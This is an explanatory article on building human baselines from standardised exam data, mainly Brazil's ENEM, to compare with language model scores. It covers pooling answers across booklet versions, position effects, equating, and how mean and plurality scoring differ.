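# Comparing language model accuracy with human answers on standardised exams

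## What does a standardised exam record about human performance?

A standardised exam gives every candidate the same or equivalent questions under the same rules, and marks all answers by the same method. Governments use such exams to certify schooling, and universities use them to choose students. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also answer exam questions, and researchers often report the percentage a model gets right. A score of 70% could be poor or very good depending on how hard the exam is, so researchers look for a human result to compare it with, which they call a human baseline.

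Some exam authorities publish records of how candidates answered, and researchers can take a human baseline from them. Brazil publishes such records for the Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio (ENEM), the national exam that Brazilians take around the end of secondary school and that many universities use for admission.

### One item and its answers

An item is one exam question together with its answer options. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures Within the Framework of Standardized National* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translates one from the Humanities section of ENEM 2022. It describes two sisters born in Lebanon, which registers a child only if the parents are Lebanese. Their parents are Syrian but unmarried, and Syria registers only the children of officially married couples. Candidates had to choose the sisters' socio-political condition from exiled, stateless, fugitives,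 refugees and clandestine. The correct option, "stateless", is called the key, and the four wrong options are called distractors.

Suppose that 1,000 candidates faced this item and answered as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A: exiled | 110 | 11% |
| B: stateless (key) | 520 | 52% |
| C: fugitives | 40 | 4% |
| D: refugees | 270 | 27% |
| E: clandestine | 40 | 4% |
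| Blank | 20 | 2% |

The right-hand column shows the item's answer distribution, which is the share of respondents who chose each option, with blanks on a separate line. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, define item facility as the proportion of test takers who answered the item correctly, so here it is 520/1,000, or 0.52. High facility means an easy item. The 20 blanks stay in the denominator because those people took the test and did not get the item right. Excluding them would raise the facility only slightly, to 520/980, or about 0.53, but the difference could be large for a hard item at the end of a long exam.

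The 52% who answered correctly may include some who guessed, since a blind guess among five options is right one time in five. If a share *k* of the candidates know the answer and everyone else guesses evenly, the facility is *k* + (1 − *k*)/5. A facility of 0.52 then gives *k* = 0.4, so perhaps only 400 people knew the answer. But the answer distribution is evidence against even guessing. Blind guessing by the other 600 would put about 120 people on each distractor, whereas in the table 270 chose "refugees" and only 40 chose "fugitives". Many of those who answered incorrectly were probably confusing two legal conditions. The counts for the wrong options are worth having because the facility alone can't reveal this.

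An item's facility depends on the group answering it as well as on the item itself. The facility of the Lebanon item would presumably rise if law students answered it, even with the same wording. An item's number on the page does not identify it, because exam authorities often print several versions of a test with the same items in a different order.

### How ENEM works

Inep, the research institute of Brazil's education ministry, runs ENEM. From 1998 to 2008 the exam had 63 questions that cut across school subjects. According to Inep's *Microdados Enem 2019* (2020), a guide to the public data, a 2009 reform replaced them with 180 multiple-choice items and an essay, and many federal universities began using the new exam to select students.

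The 180 items fall into four sections of 45: Languages, Humanities, Natural Sciences and Mathematics. Each item has five options, A to E. Under the rules for the 2026 exam (Inep, 2026), candidates had five and a half hours on one Sunday for Languages, Humanities and the essay, and five hours on the next Sunday for Natural Sciences and Mathematics. The second day allowed an average of three minutes and twenty seconds per item.

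Each candidate chooses English or Spanish when enrolling and answers five Languages items in that language, so a candidate answers 180 of the 185 items. An item's facility therefore describes everyone who sat the section, except on the English and Spanish items, where it describes only the candidates who chose that language.

Two people independently mark the ENEM essay on five criteria, each worth up to 200 points, and more markers are added if the two disagree by too much. Essays can't be tallied by option like multiple-choice answers, and most of them are private. Locatelli and colleagues looked for human essays from 2022 and could assemble only 61, of which 27 were published essays with full marks and 34 came from a website where students submit practice work. The large human baseline for ENEM therefore covers the multiple-choice items but not the essays.

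ENEM's public records, which Inep calls microdata, are unusually detailed. According to gov.br's *Decisão 052/2025* (2025), they contain one record per participant, with a masked number in place of the enrolment number and no names or dates of birth. Locatelli and colleagues report that the 2022 records include each person's answers and marks, gender, race and age, some facts about the school, and replies to a questionnaire about the family's social and economic situation. A separate file gives the correct answer to every item, its position in each printed booklet and the skill it tests. By combining the files, a researcher can compare how the poorest and richest candidates answered the Lebanon item.

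Inep has changed the format to protect personal data. It omitted candidates' school codes from the 2020 to 2023 records. From the 2024 edition, it publishes participants and results in separate tables, with school codes restored to the results but masked for schools with fewer than 10 participants, according to a contributor to the open-data project Base dos Dados, thaismdr (2026), in *[Data] br_inep_enem*. Anyone repeating the comparison by social group on a recent edition would first need to check whether those tables can still be joined person by person.

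### What different levels of exam data can answer

The complete record of an exam's multiple-choice answers is a grid with a row for each candidate, a column for each item and the chosen letter in every cell. A researcher who has the grid can calculate any statistic about those answers. Most exam authorities release much less, and the questions a researcher can study depend on how the authority summarised the data.

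Counting the answers in each column gives the number of test takers who picked each option on that item. Säuberli and colleagues used data of this kind for 549 reading, history and economics items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government programme that tests pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. They also used 504 reading items from Cambridge tests for learners of English. Because they knew what share of test takers had picked each option, they could examine which items people found hard, which wrong options they tended to pick, and whether a language model had trouble with the same items.

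Test designers like to know an item's discrimination, which is the correlation between people's scores on that item and their scores on the whole test. If strong candidates do no better on an item than weak ones, something is probably wrong with it. Säuberli and colleagues left discrimination out of their analysis because their datasets contained neither individual people's answers nor discrimination values already calculated from them.

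Option counts do not show how total scores were distributed among candidates. On a two-item test where 50 out of 100 candidates answered each item correctly, the same 50 people may have got both right, so that half the group scored two and the other half zero, or every candidate may have got exactly one right. The counts are identical in both cases, but a model that gets one item right scores higher than half of the candidates in the first case and ties with all of them in the second.

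Adding up the correct answers in each row gives a total score per person. Researchers can use these totals to measure how widely candidates differ and to count how many did better than a given model. However, the totals don't show which items each person answered correctly. If a person and a model both score 30 out of 45, a researcher can't tell from the totals whether they share most of their mistakes or only a few.

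Newspapers report exam results in their most condensed form, such as average marks. Congresso em Foco's *Enem 2024 teve queda em nota máxima nas redações* reported that the average ENEM mark in mathematics fell from 535 in 2023 to 529 in 2024, while the average in Languages rose from 516 to 528. Inep also publishes statistical summaries with tables by region and state, which gov.br's *Decisão 140/2022* (2022) describes. Figures like these can show whether results rose or fell, or how one state compares with another. If an authority publishes the full distribution of marks, readers can also find where a given mark would rank. Inep calculates its marks with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and an item's properties. A mark of 529 is therefore not a number of correct answers, and readers cannot compare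 it with a language model's "70% correct" without converting one into the other.

Even when the grid of students' answers is public, someone has to count them. A Brazilian citizen asked Inep for, among other things, the percentage of students who had marked A, B, C, D and E on each question. The request reached the CMRI (2025), a federal commission that hears appeals over access to information, and failed. The commission found that the citizen could get some of the figures directly from the public records, and that others were aggregates that Inep does not normally calculate and that would take too much staff time. The applicant had objected that processing the tables took technical skills that an ordinary person lacks. Locatelli and colleagues calculated the answer distribution of every item in the 2022 exam themselves.

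### Three places to get a human baseline

AI researchers have usually recruited people to establish a human baseline. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) criticises how this was done for SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two well-known language-understanding benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for comparing models). For six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, its makers hired workers through an online marketplace, gave them 100 examples per task and took the majority answer of five workers as the human answer. Another task had four annotators in total, and yet another used the average of individual scores instead of a vote. Where pay was disclosed, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low rates led to careless work.

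The models answered the full test sets. On BoolQ, a task with yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 examples, about 3% of the test set. They scored 89.0%, and ST-MoE-32B, one of the leading models of the time, scored 92.4%. With 100 examples, the standard error of the human score is about 3.1 percentage points, nearly as large as the model's lead, so a different sample could have closed the gap.

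Recruiting participants still has advantages. The researcher decides who takes part and what help they may use, and can write new questions that are not in any model's training data. Recruiting more people and paying them better would fix several of the faults that Declerck and colleagues found.

A second source is the cohort of a real exam, meaning the people who sat it on a particular occasion. Such cohorts can be very large. About 3.4 million people sat both days of ENEM 2025, according to O Popular's *MEC libera notas do Enem 2025 nesta sexta (16)*. Emerenciano (2026) reported in *Enem 2026 tem 32% de abstenção e maior índice desde pandemia* that about 5 million enrolled for 2026, though some 1.6 million of them missed the first day. No research budget could pay for that many participants. Because the facility of an item is counted over the whole cohort, it has no sampling error as a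 measure of how that cohort answered. People and model can also be given exactly the same items, which avoids the mismatch that spoiled the BoolQ comparison. However, a score on the Mathematics section still depends on only 45 items, no matter how many people sit the exam.

Exam results are also attractive because candidates who want a university place have a strong reason to try, while someone paid $3.60 an hour may not. This is true of most candidates at best, because ENEM also admits people under 18 who are not yet finishing school and take it for practice, and Inep does not let them use their results for admission.

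The third source is an estimate of what a specialist in the subject would score. Researchers can get it by having specialists answer the items, or infer it from the marks of the best candidates. Comparing AI systems with experts is an older tradition. Declerck and colleagues recall that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, and that its quiz program Watson faced two *Jeopardy!* champions, and they contrast this with the vague human baselines common in language research. Expert and cohort figures measure different things. The typical ENEM candidate isn't a specialist in any of the four sections, so a model can do better than the cohort in Natural Sciences and still do worse than a chemist on the chemistry items.

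None of these exams exists to support such comparisons. According to Inep, ENEM's main purpose is to assess each participant individually at the end of secondary school. Ranking candidates for university admission is one of six listed uses, and it is optional. NovoEste's *Enem registra aumento na participação de alunos da rede pública* (2026) reported that since 2026 the government has also used ENEM to judge the quality of secondary education, which a separate assessment called Saeb previously did. All of these uses require answers only from Brazil's school leavers, not from a cross-section of its adults or of humanity.

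An exam's purpose also affects which items it includes. Items that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong are of little use to a designer who wants to tell candidates apart, and the designer may also drop other items with low discrimination. So if the average candidate answers half of a paper correctly, that score partly reflects the choice of items. The same candidates would have set a higher baseline on an easier paper.

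## How are answers from different versions of a test pooled?

Inep prints every ENEM test in several versions, so a researcher who wants to know how the whole cohort answered an item first has to collect the answers to it from every version. This is called pooling.

Each day of ENEM 2019 had four regular booklets, which Inep identified by colour. They contained the same items in different orders to make cheating harder, since a candidate who copied letters from a neighbour with another colour would mostly be answering the wrong items. In the master's thesis *Avaliação da equidade dos cadernos de matemática do Enem 2017*, Almeida (2020) studied whether the booklets were equally hard and matched the items across the four 2017 Mathematics booklets. Question 136 in the yellow booklet was question 139 in the blue one, 140 in the grey and 147 in the pink. Pooling answers by question number would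 therefore mix different items.

### Matching answers to items

Inep also gives every item a code that stays the same in all the booklets, and Locatelli and colleagues used it to pool the answers to the 2022 exam. A candidate's record shows which booklet the person had and a string of letters in the order of that booklet. Inep's item file shows which code belongs to each position. If the tenth letter in a grey-booklet record is C, the researcher looks up the tenth item of the grey booklet and adds one C to the count for its code. After doing this for every candidate, whatever the colour, the researcher has a single set of counts per item and can turn them into shares:

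P(a | q) = n(a, q) / n(q)

Here q is an item, n(q) is the number of responses to it, and n(a, q) is the number of those responses that were a. Locatelli and colleagues allow six values of a: the five letters and an asterisk, which evidently stands for a response with no usable letter, usually a blank. The six shares, n(a, q)/n(q), add to 1, and the share for the correct answer is the item's facility.

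The formula works only if a letter means the same option in every booklet. Suppose half the candidates got the Lebanon item with "stateless" as B and "refugees" as D, and the other half got those two options swapped. If 52% of each half chose "stateless" and 27% chose "refugees", the pooled counts would show 39.5% for both B and D, and the item would look much harder than it was. The researcher would have to translate each letter into the option it stood for before pooling the counts.

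In its guide to the 2019 records, Inep mentions a different order of questions but does not mention the order of the options. Itabira Online (2025), a local news site, reported that the order of the questions was the only difference between the colours on the second day of ENEM 2025, which implies that the options stayed in place. Researchers can check this by comparing each item's key across the booklets in Inep's item file. If Inep shuffled the five options at random, an item's key would keep its letter from one colour to another one time in five, so 45 matching keys would practically rule out random shuffling. To rule out a design that moves only the distractors, researchers would also have to compare the printed booklets, which Inep publishes.

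### How much weight each version gets

Suppose that 1,000,000 candidates saw an item in one booklet and 50% answered it correctly, while 500,000 saw it in another and 44% answered it correctly (the numbers are invented). In total, 500,000 + 220,000 = 720,000 of the 1,500,000 candidates answered correctly, so the pooled facility is 0.48. The plain average of the two percentages is 47%, or 0.47. The pooled figure is higher because it weights each version by its number of candidates: ⅔ × 0.50 + ⅓ × 0.44 = 0.48.

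The correct figure for how the cohort did is 0.48. The plain average can be better for measuring the item's difficulty. If candidates got their booklets at random and one booklet merely had a larger print run, the gap between 0.50 and 0.44 must come from the booklets, perhaps from the item's position in them. There is no reason to give one position twice the weight of the other, so a researcher who wants the item's average difficulty across both positions should count them equally.

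Equal weights give a misleading average when one version has very few candidates. If four booklets have a million candidates each and a facility of 0.50, and a fifth booklet for candidates with a disability has 4,000 candidates and a facility of 0.30, the plain average is 0.46, although 49.98% of all candidates answered correctly. If the versions went to different groups, such as one to each region, neither the plain average nor the candidate-weighted average separates the item's difficulty from differences between the groups. Someone who wanted a figure for all school leavers could then weight each region by its share of school leavers.

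For the regular ENEM colours the choice barely matters, because the groups are almost the same size. Almeida analysed final-year pupils aged 16 to 19 and found these results for one Mathematics item:

| Booklet | Position in the section | Candidates | Facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 2 | 291,597 | 0.614 |
| Yellow | 6 | 292,823 | 0.608 |
| Pink | 9 | 292,049 | 0.603 |
| Blue | 43 | 292,517 | 0.496 |

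Both methods give 0.580, but none of the four groups had a facility near that value. Three were at about 0.61, and the fourth, which saw the item third from the end, was at about 0.50.

### The cost of a late position

Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, used the shuffled booklets to measure how much a late position lowers accuracy. The data cover about 15 million high-school students who took ENEM between 2009 and 2016. Candidates received their booklets at random, and those given different colours had similar backgrounds, so differences in ability cannot explain a gap between colours on the same item. On one Natural Sciences item, 40.8% of candidates answered correctly when it was 46th in the day's booklet and 29.9% when it was 87th.

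To combine all such comparisons, Reyes fitted an equation to the share of correct answers C on item j in booklet b:

C(j, b) = α(j) + β × position(j, b) + error

Each item has its own constant α(j), which accounts for its difficulty. The slope β therefore depends only on how students do on the same item in different positions. Reyes estimated a loss of 0.08 percentage points per position, or about 7 points over a day of 90 items. That is a lot on an exam where the average student in the sample got 34.3% right. Without the constants, the share correct fell by 21.4 points over the day, so about two-thirds of that decline came from differences between the items.

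Reyes interprets the effect as mental fatigue. Running out of time could also lower results on late items, but a human baseline includes the loss either way.

Pooling averages out only part of this effect, because Inep changes the order of items within each section but not the order of the sections. Mathematics now follows Natural Sciences on the second day, so in booklets of every colour a Mathematics item comes on average 45 places later than a Natural Sciences item. At Reyes's rate, that would lower the Mathematics item's facility by about 3.6 points, and no weighting of the colours can correct for this.

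Individual items can also differ greatly from the average slope. In Almeida's comparison, between 12.7% and 15.0% of candidates answered one hard item correctly in all four colours, and the lowest figure was at its earliest position. For another item, 28.7% answered correctly when it was second in the pink booklet and 34.0% when it was ninth in the blue, so candidates did better when it came later. With nearly 300,000 people per colour, chance cannot explain a gap of five points. Almeida points out that the answer to one item can influence the answer to another, so the items around a question may matter as well as its position.

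The order of the items also had a small effect on marks. Almeida's pink group averaged 521.3 points on the ENEM scale and the yellow group 527.7. Each booklet had 14 items that Almeida classed as easy or very easy, but six of them came in the last third of the pink booklet and only two in the last third of the yellow. Tired candidates may lose marks on an easy item near the end, whereas most would miss a hard item anyway. The gap is about 6% of a standard deviation, which hardly affects a comparison with a language model but could matter to someone just below the cut-off for a popular course.

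The same shuffling lets a researcher estimate results without the position effect. Reyes calculated the expected share of correct answers for each item if it came first in the exam. This would be a reasonable second baseline, alongside the pooled one, for a model that receives one item at a time. However, it estimates how rested candidates would perform, and most items never come first in any booklet.

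### Accessible versions, languages and void items

Besides the four regular versions of ENEM, Inep lists 2019 booklets in large and extra-large print, an orange "reader" booklet that corresponds to the one in braille, and a green booklet that accompanies a video in Libras, Brazilian Sign Language. Colour alone does not reliably identify a version. The large-print booklets of 2019 were labelled yellow on the first day and grey on the second, like two of the regular ones. Green was the colour of the sign-language version in 2019, but according to Itabira Online it was a regular colour on the first day of ENEM 2025.

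Candidates receive the accessible versions because of a disability, so a gap between the orange and blue booklets could come from the wording, the order or the candidates themselves. These groups are also so small that if a poor description of a graph made an item impossible for blind candidates, the pooled facility would hardly change. Reyes left out students with special accommodations, while Locatelli and colleagues pooled the answers regardless of booklet colour. The two choices should give nearly the same figures for the cohort as a whole.

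The orange version affects the models' results much more than the human figures. Locatelli and colleagues gave the models only this version, because it follows every image with a detailed description in words. On an item with a graph, the human figure therefore comes almost entirely from people who looked at the graph, while the model answers from a written description of it. The description could make the item easier by stating a value that sighted candidates had to read off an axis, or harder if the solution depends on noticing a shape. A separate comparison on items without images would avoid this problem.

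Locatelli and colleagues describe the colour versions as containing "mostly" the same items, so some items may appear in only one version. If an item appears only in the orange booklet, all the human answers under its code come from people who sat that version. The researcher would then be using a small and unusual group as the baseline for that item, and nothing in the formula would show this.

The candidates who answer the English and Spanish items are also self-selected. In *Analyzing the Equity of the Brazilian National High School Exam*, Guardieiro, Raimundo and Poco counted how many students finishing school in 2019 chose each language. Roughly five in six high-income candidates took English, while more than half of the low-income candidates took Spanish. If an English item has a higher facility than a Spanish one, that may be because its respondents had more money and better schools.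 Locatelli and colleagues gave the models both sets, so the models' Languages test had 50 items, while a person's has 45. Dividing the number of correct human answers by all candidates, instead of by those who chose the language, would make all ten foreign-language items look very hard.

Inep sometimes voids an item after the exam. Itabira Online reported that Inep voided three items in 2025, two days after the second exam Sunday, because similar questions had appeared in a YouTube livestream before the exam. Some candidates may have seen the livestream. Locatelli and colleagues left out one void Mathematics item from 2022, which reduced the models' test from 185 items to 184. Researchers must also exclude void items from the human scores. If candidates got 40% of the other 44 Mathematics items right and a researcher counted everyone as wrong on the void one, the human score would drop to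 39.1%.

### When the versions hold different items

Researchers cannot match answers by code when versions share no items, which can happen within ENEM. In 2017, according to Almeida, power cuts in three municipalities affected 3,500 candidates, and Inep arranged a new test for them in December. Researchers have to count answers to new items separately from answers to the main exam.

Vietnam's national graduation exam has this problem on a much larger scale. The education ministry distributes 24 or 48 official variants of each paper. For *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had the answer keys for 20 subject-years, meaning one subject in one year, such as History 2025. In 15 of the 20, the variants fell into groups with different content. A researcher who had the candidates' answers could match items within a group, as in ENEM, after checking whether the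 order of the answer options had changed, but would have no items to match between groups.

Nguyen and colleagues instead used published marks to rank each model among the candidates who sat the same subject in the same year. Their collection covers 22 variants of 21 exams, so the models answered only one variant of nearly every exam, while the candidates' marks came from all of that exam's variants. The ranking is fair if the groups of variants were equally hard, but a distribution of marks for the whole cohort cannot show whether they were.

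Test designers handle differences in difficulty between versions by equating, or converting marks to a common scale. This is easiest when candidates get their versions at random, because the groups are then equally able on average. If the average mark is then 6.2 on one version and 5.9 on the other, the second was harder by 0.3 marks, and the designer can add 0.3 to every mark on it. More refined methods also adjust for the spread of the marks, or treat two marks as equal if the same share of candidates scored below each.

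Versions from different years are not taken by random groups of candidates. In Vietnam, a mark of 6.00 in Economics and Law beat 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the two exams differed in difficulty, which is very likely given such a large change. However, a much weaker group of candidates in 2026 would have produced the same pattern.

Items that appear in both versions can separate the two explanations. Suppose that two groups take different versions with some items in common (the numbers are again invented):

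| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common items | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Other items | 62% | 47% | 15 points |

Both groups answered the common items, so the 10-point gap on those items measures how much weaker the second group is. The gap on the other items is 15 points, which suggests that the second version's items were about 5 points harder. This calculation assumes that the groups would differ by the same amount on all items. That is more believable if the common items are representative of the whole test.

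Exam authorities that use IRT can link versions through the same kind of overlap. This relies on invariance, which means that people of equal ability should have the same chance of answering an item correctly, whichever group they belong to. Guardieiro and colleagues tested this on ENEM 2019 by comparing groups of candidates with similar marks. They found no consistent advantage for any group in Mathematics or Humanities, but the English and Spanish items were easier for high-income candidates than for low-income ones with similar marks. An English item would therefore be a bad link between a rich region and a poor one, because it would exaggerate the difference in ability.

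Moving an item can cause a similar error. If the Natural Sciences item from Reyes's study were a common item, placed 46th in one version and 87th in the other, the group taking the second version would look about 11 points weaker on it because of its position, not their ability. Designers can reduce this risk by printing common items in about the same place in every version.

Equating makes marks from different versions of a test comparable, but it can't show which distractors candidates would have chosen on items they never saw. An item's answer distribution can therefore include only answers from candidates whose version contained that item.

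### Surveys that give each pupil part of the items

In some surveys, the designers divide the items among pupils on purpose. Those behind NAEP and PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, want to cover more material than one pupil could answer in a sitting. They group the items into blocks and give each pupil a booklet with only some of the blocks. Here is a small invented design with seven blocks, A to G:

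| Booklet | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D |
| 2 | B | C | E |
| 3 | C | D | F |
| 4 | D | E | G |
| 5 | E | F | A |
| 6 | F | G | B |
| 7 | G | A | C |

Every block appears in three booklets, once in each position, and any two blocks appear together in exactly one booklet. If 7,000 pupils receive the booklets at random and in equal numbers, 3,000 answer each item: 1,000 near the beginning, 1,000 in the middle and 1,000 near the end. Position therefore affects all blocks equally, unlike in ENEM, where the sections have a fixed order. The shared blocks also link the booklets, so analysts can use IRT to place all the pupils on one scale.

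Pooling the answers to an item works well here because the 3,000 pupils who saw it are a random subset of the 7,000. Their result therefore estimates the facility for everyone, with a standard error of at most 0.9 percentage points in a simple random sample. Real surveys use more complicated sampling, and analysts weight each pupil's answers by the number of pupils in the population whom that pupil represents. The NAEP percentages that Säuberli and colleagues compared with language models come from a survey of this type.

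Each pupil in such a survey sees only three-sevenths of the questions. A researcher can average the facilities (the proportion of pupils who answered each question correctly) over all seven blocks and compare the result with a model's percentage, but cannot count how many pupils outscored the model on the full set.

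## Which summary of the answers should count as the human score?

Pooling gives a researcher one distribution of human answers per item. A model's result is usually a single percentage, so the researcher has to reduce the human distributions to one number. Researchers do this in several ways, and the results can differ by 20 percentage points on the same answers.

### Four ways to score a group

Let P(key | q) be the share of respondents who chose the correct option on item q, which is the item's facility, and let N be the number of items. Mean accuracy is the average facility:

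mean accuracy = [P(key | 1) + … + P(key | N)] / N

When every candidate answers every item, the share of all answers that are correct equals the mean of the candidates' individual scores, because both figures divide the same number of correct answers by the same total. It is also the expected score of a candidate picked at random.

Plurality accuracy treats the group as if it handed in a single answer sheet and chose each answer by vote. An item counts as right if the key was the group's most common answer:

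plurality accuracy = (number of items on which the key beats every distractor) / N

Strict-majority accuracy sets a higher bar, since more than half of the group must choose the key:

strict-majority accuracy = (number of items with P(key | q) > 0.5) / N

An option with more than half of the answers always leads, so strict-majority accuracy can never exceed plurality accuracy.

A researcher who wants to know what strong candidates can do may use a high percentile. The 95th-percentile score is the lowest score that at least 95% of candidates did not exceed. Calculating it requires each candidate's total score, whereas the other three summaries need only the option counts.

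Here is an invented test of five items:

| Item | Share choosing the key | Share choosing the top distractor | Key leads? | Key above half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | No | No |

Mean accuracy is (0.60 + 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15)/5 = 0.41. The correct answer is the most common choice on three of the five items, so plurality accuracy is 0.60. More than half of the people choose it on two items, so strict-majority accuracy is 0.40. On a longer test with the same mix of items, a model that scored 50% would be nine points above the human mean but ten points below human plurality accuracy.

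The table can't be used to work out a percentile, but real ENEM data can. Moraes, Pontes and Soares (2025), in *A Matemática no Enem 2023*, counted the correct Mathematics answers of 2,165,689 candidates who were finishing school and sat the regular booklets. The mean was about 15 of the 45 items, or 33%. Half of the candidates got 13 or fewer right (29%), and three-quarters got 19 or fewer (42%). A minority of strong candidates pulls the mean above the median, so a model with 14 correct answers would outscore more than half of the candidates but score below the mean.

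### Why a vote exaggerates

Plurality accuracy was higher than the mean in the invented test, but it can be lower on hard items. Suppose the correct answers to five other items have shares of 0.45, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and the most popular wrong answers have 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. Mean accuracy is 0.31. Plurality accuracy is 0.20, because the correct answer leads only on the first item, and strict-majority accuracy is zero, because no correct answer has more than half the responses.

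Voting has this effect because it ignores the size of the lead. If 31% choose the key and 30% choose the top distractor, the item counts as fully right, although 69% of the group did not choose the key. If the shares are swapped, the item counts as fully wrong.

The same thing happens in small panels, though less completely. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

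10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 0.8 this is 0.94, and for *p* = 0.4 it is 0.32. Adding voters pushes the first figure towards 1 and the second towards 0. With five options, the key can win with less than half of the votes, because it only has to get more votes than the most popular distractor. This is easy when the wrong answers are spread out.

A high plurality score can therefore come from a group that knows very little. If 10% of candidates know the answer to each item and the rest guess evenly among five options, the correct answer gets 28% of the responses and each wrong option gets 18%. The group scores 100% by plurality and 28% by the mean. If instead 49% know the answer to each item and the other 51% all choose the same wrong option, the group scores zero by plurality and 49% by the mean. Plurality accuracy depends on how many mistakes people make and on whether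 they make the same ones. It is a reasonable measure of how well the group would do if it pooled its answers, but candidates sit exams individually.

### The ENEM scores by social group

Locatelli and colleagues divided the candidates of ENEM 2022 into eight groups by socioeconomic status, from I (lowest) to VIII (highest), and published a table of scores for each group. Its caption describes the figures as the average percentage of correct answers. The figures themselves suggest something else. Below, each one is followed by the number of items that would produce it:

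| Group | Languages (of 50) | Humanities (of 45) | Natural Sciences (of 45) | Mathematics (of 44) | All (of 184) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.68 (34) | 0.66 (30) | 0.24 (11) | 0.27 (12) | 0.47 (87) |
| II | 0.70 (35) | 0.66 (30) | 0.26 (12) | 0.31 (14) | 0.49 (91) |
| III | 0.76 (38) | 0.73 (33) | 0.28 (13) | 0.38 (17) | 0.54 (101) |
| IV | 0.80 (40) | 0.73 (33) | 0.28 (13) | 0.40 (18) | 0.56 (104) |
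| V | 0.80 (40) | 0.73 (33) | 0.33 (15) | 0.43 (19) | 0.58 (107) |
| VI | 0.86 (43) | 0.82 (37) | 0.42 (19) | 0.56 (25) | 0.67 (124) |
| VII | 0.88 (44) | 0.86 (39) | 0.55 (25) | 0.59 (26) | 0.72 (134) |
| VIII | 0.90 (45) | 0.88 (40) | 0.60 (27) | 0.68 (30) | 0.77 (142) |

Every figure equals a whole number of items divided by the length of the section, truncated to two decimals. For example, 30/45 is 0.666…, which appears as 0.66. In every row, the four counts add up to the overall count.

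Averages over large groups of people would not all correspond to whole numbers of items, as these scores do. In the 50-item Languages section, a whole number of items always gives an even number of hundredths, and all eight published figures are even. If even and odd were equally likely, that would happen by chance once in 256 times. In the 45-item and 44-item sections, fewer than half of all two-decimal figures correspond to a whole number of items, yet all 24 published ones do. Groups III, IV and V also have exactly the same Humanities score, which would be a strange coincidence for three averages but is common for counts of items.

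The score of a typical candidate in each group, such as the median, would also be a whole number of items. But a candidate answers only 45 of the 50 Languages items, and no whole number out of 45 gives 0.70 or 0.90. The most likely explanation is that Locatelli and colleagues checked whether each group as a whole got each item right, then counted the items it got right.

They probably did this by plurality. If an item had counted only when more than half of the group chose the correct answer, more than half of group I would have had to answer correctly on each of 87 items. Even if the group barely passed one half on those items and did no better than guessing on the other 97, its mean accuracy would have been about 34%. The average student in Reyes's data for 2009 to 2016 scored the same, and the poorest group should be below the average. The 2022 exam could have been easier, so this argument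 supports plurality but doesn't prove it.

Taken literally, the caption would mean that the poorest candidates of 2022 (Group I), with 47% overall, scored about 13 points above the average student of those earlier years. In Mathematics, the three richest groups have scores of 56%, 59% and 68%, but only a quarter of the candidates Moraes and colleagues studied in 2023 scored above 42%. The years and samples differ, but a gap this wide is easier to explain if the 2022 figures are collective scores.

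Counting items by plurality can also exaggerate the differences between social groups. Suppose that 27% of a poor group choose the correct answer and 31% choose the top distractor, while in a richer group the shares are 33% and 27%. The share answering correctly is six points higher in the richer group, but the item changes from wrong to right. In Natural Sciences, the number of items counted as right rises from 11 in group I to 27 in group VIII, a difference of 36 percentage points. The gap in average scores could be much smaller.

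*Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from five Brazilian university entrance exams. It compared their ENEM 2024 results with a student baseline from Locatelli and colleagues, whose data are from 2022. All 20 models scored above the baseline in Languages, Humanities and Natural Sciences, and the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano, scored below it only in Mathematics. If the baseline comes from the collective scores, it is probably higher than the average student's score in Languages and Humanities, and the models' real lead there was larger. GPT-4.1 Nano's deficit in Mathematics might also disappear if the baseline were the mean score of about a third.

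The eight rows can't be combined into a plurality score for the whole cohort. Suppose two groups of equal size answer an item. In the first, 45% choose the key and 40% choose a distractor. In the second, 20% choose the key and 50% choose the same distractor. The most common answer is correct in one of the two groups, but it is wrong in the cohort, where 32.5% chose the key and 45% chose the distractor. Mean accuracy doesn't have this problem, because the cohort's mean is the average of the groups' means, weighted by group size.

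### What benchmark makers have chosen

Tam, Pai and colleagues (2024) used mean accuracy as the human score in *TMMLU+*, a benchmark of 22,690 multiple-choice questions in Traditional Chinese, mostly from public exams held in Taiwan between 1998 and 2023. They had records of human answers for 44 of its 66 subjects, and for each question they divided the number of correct responses by the total. People averaged 68.2%, and the best model on those subjects, Qwen-72B, scored 62.1%. The human figure describes an average test taker in each subject, but the test takers differ between subjects, which range from junior-school mathematics to veterinary pathology.

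Benchmarks that recruit people have often used votes instead. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks that preceded SuperGLUE. For most tasks, they drew 500 random test examples, collected answers from five crowd workers on each and took the most common answer. On one task with three possible labels, about 2% of examples ended in a tie, which they broke in favour of the label that was more frequent in a separate set of examples. The human score was 87.1, against 80.5 for the model BERT and 83.9 for BigBird, the leader at the time. These scores combine percentages correct with the other measures of agreement with the official labels that some tasks use.

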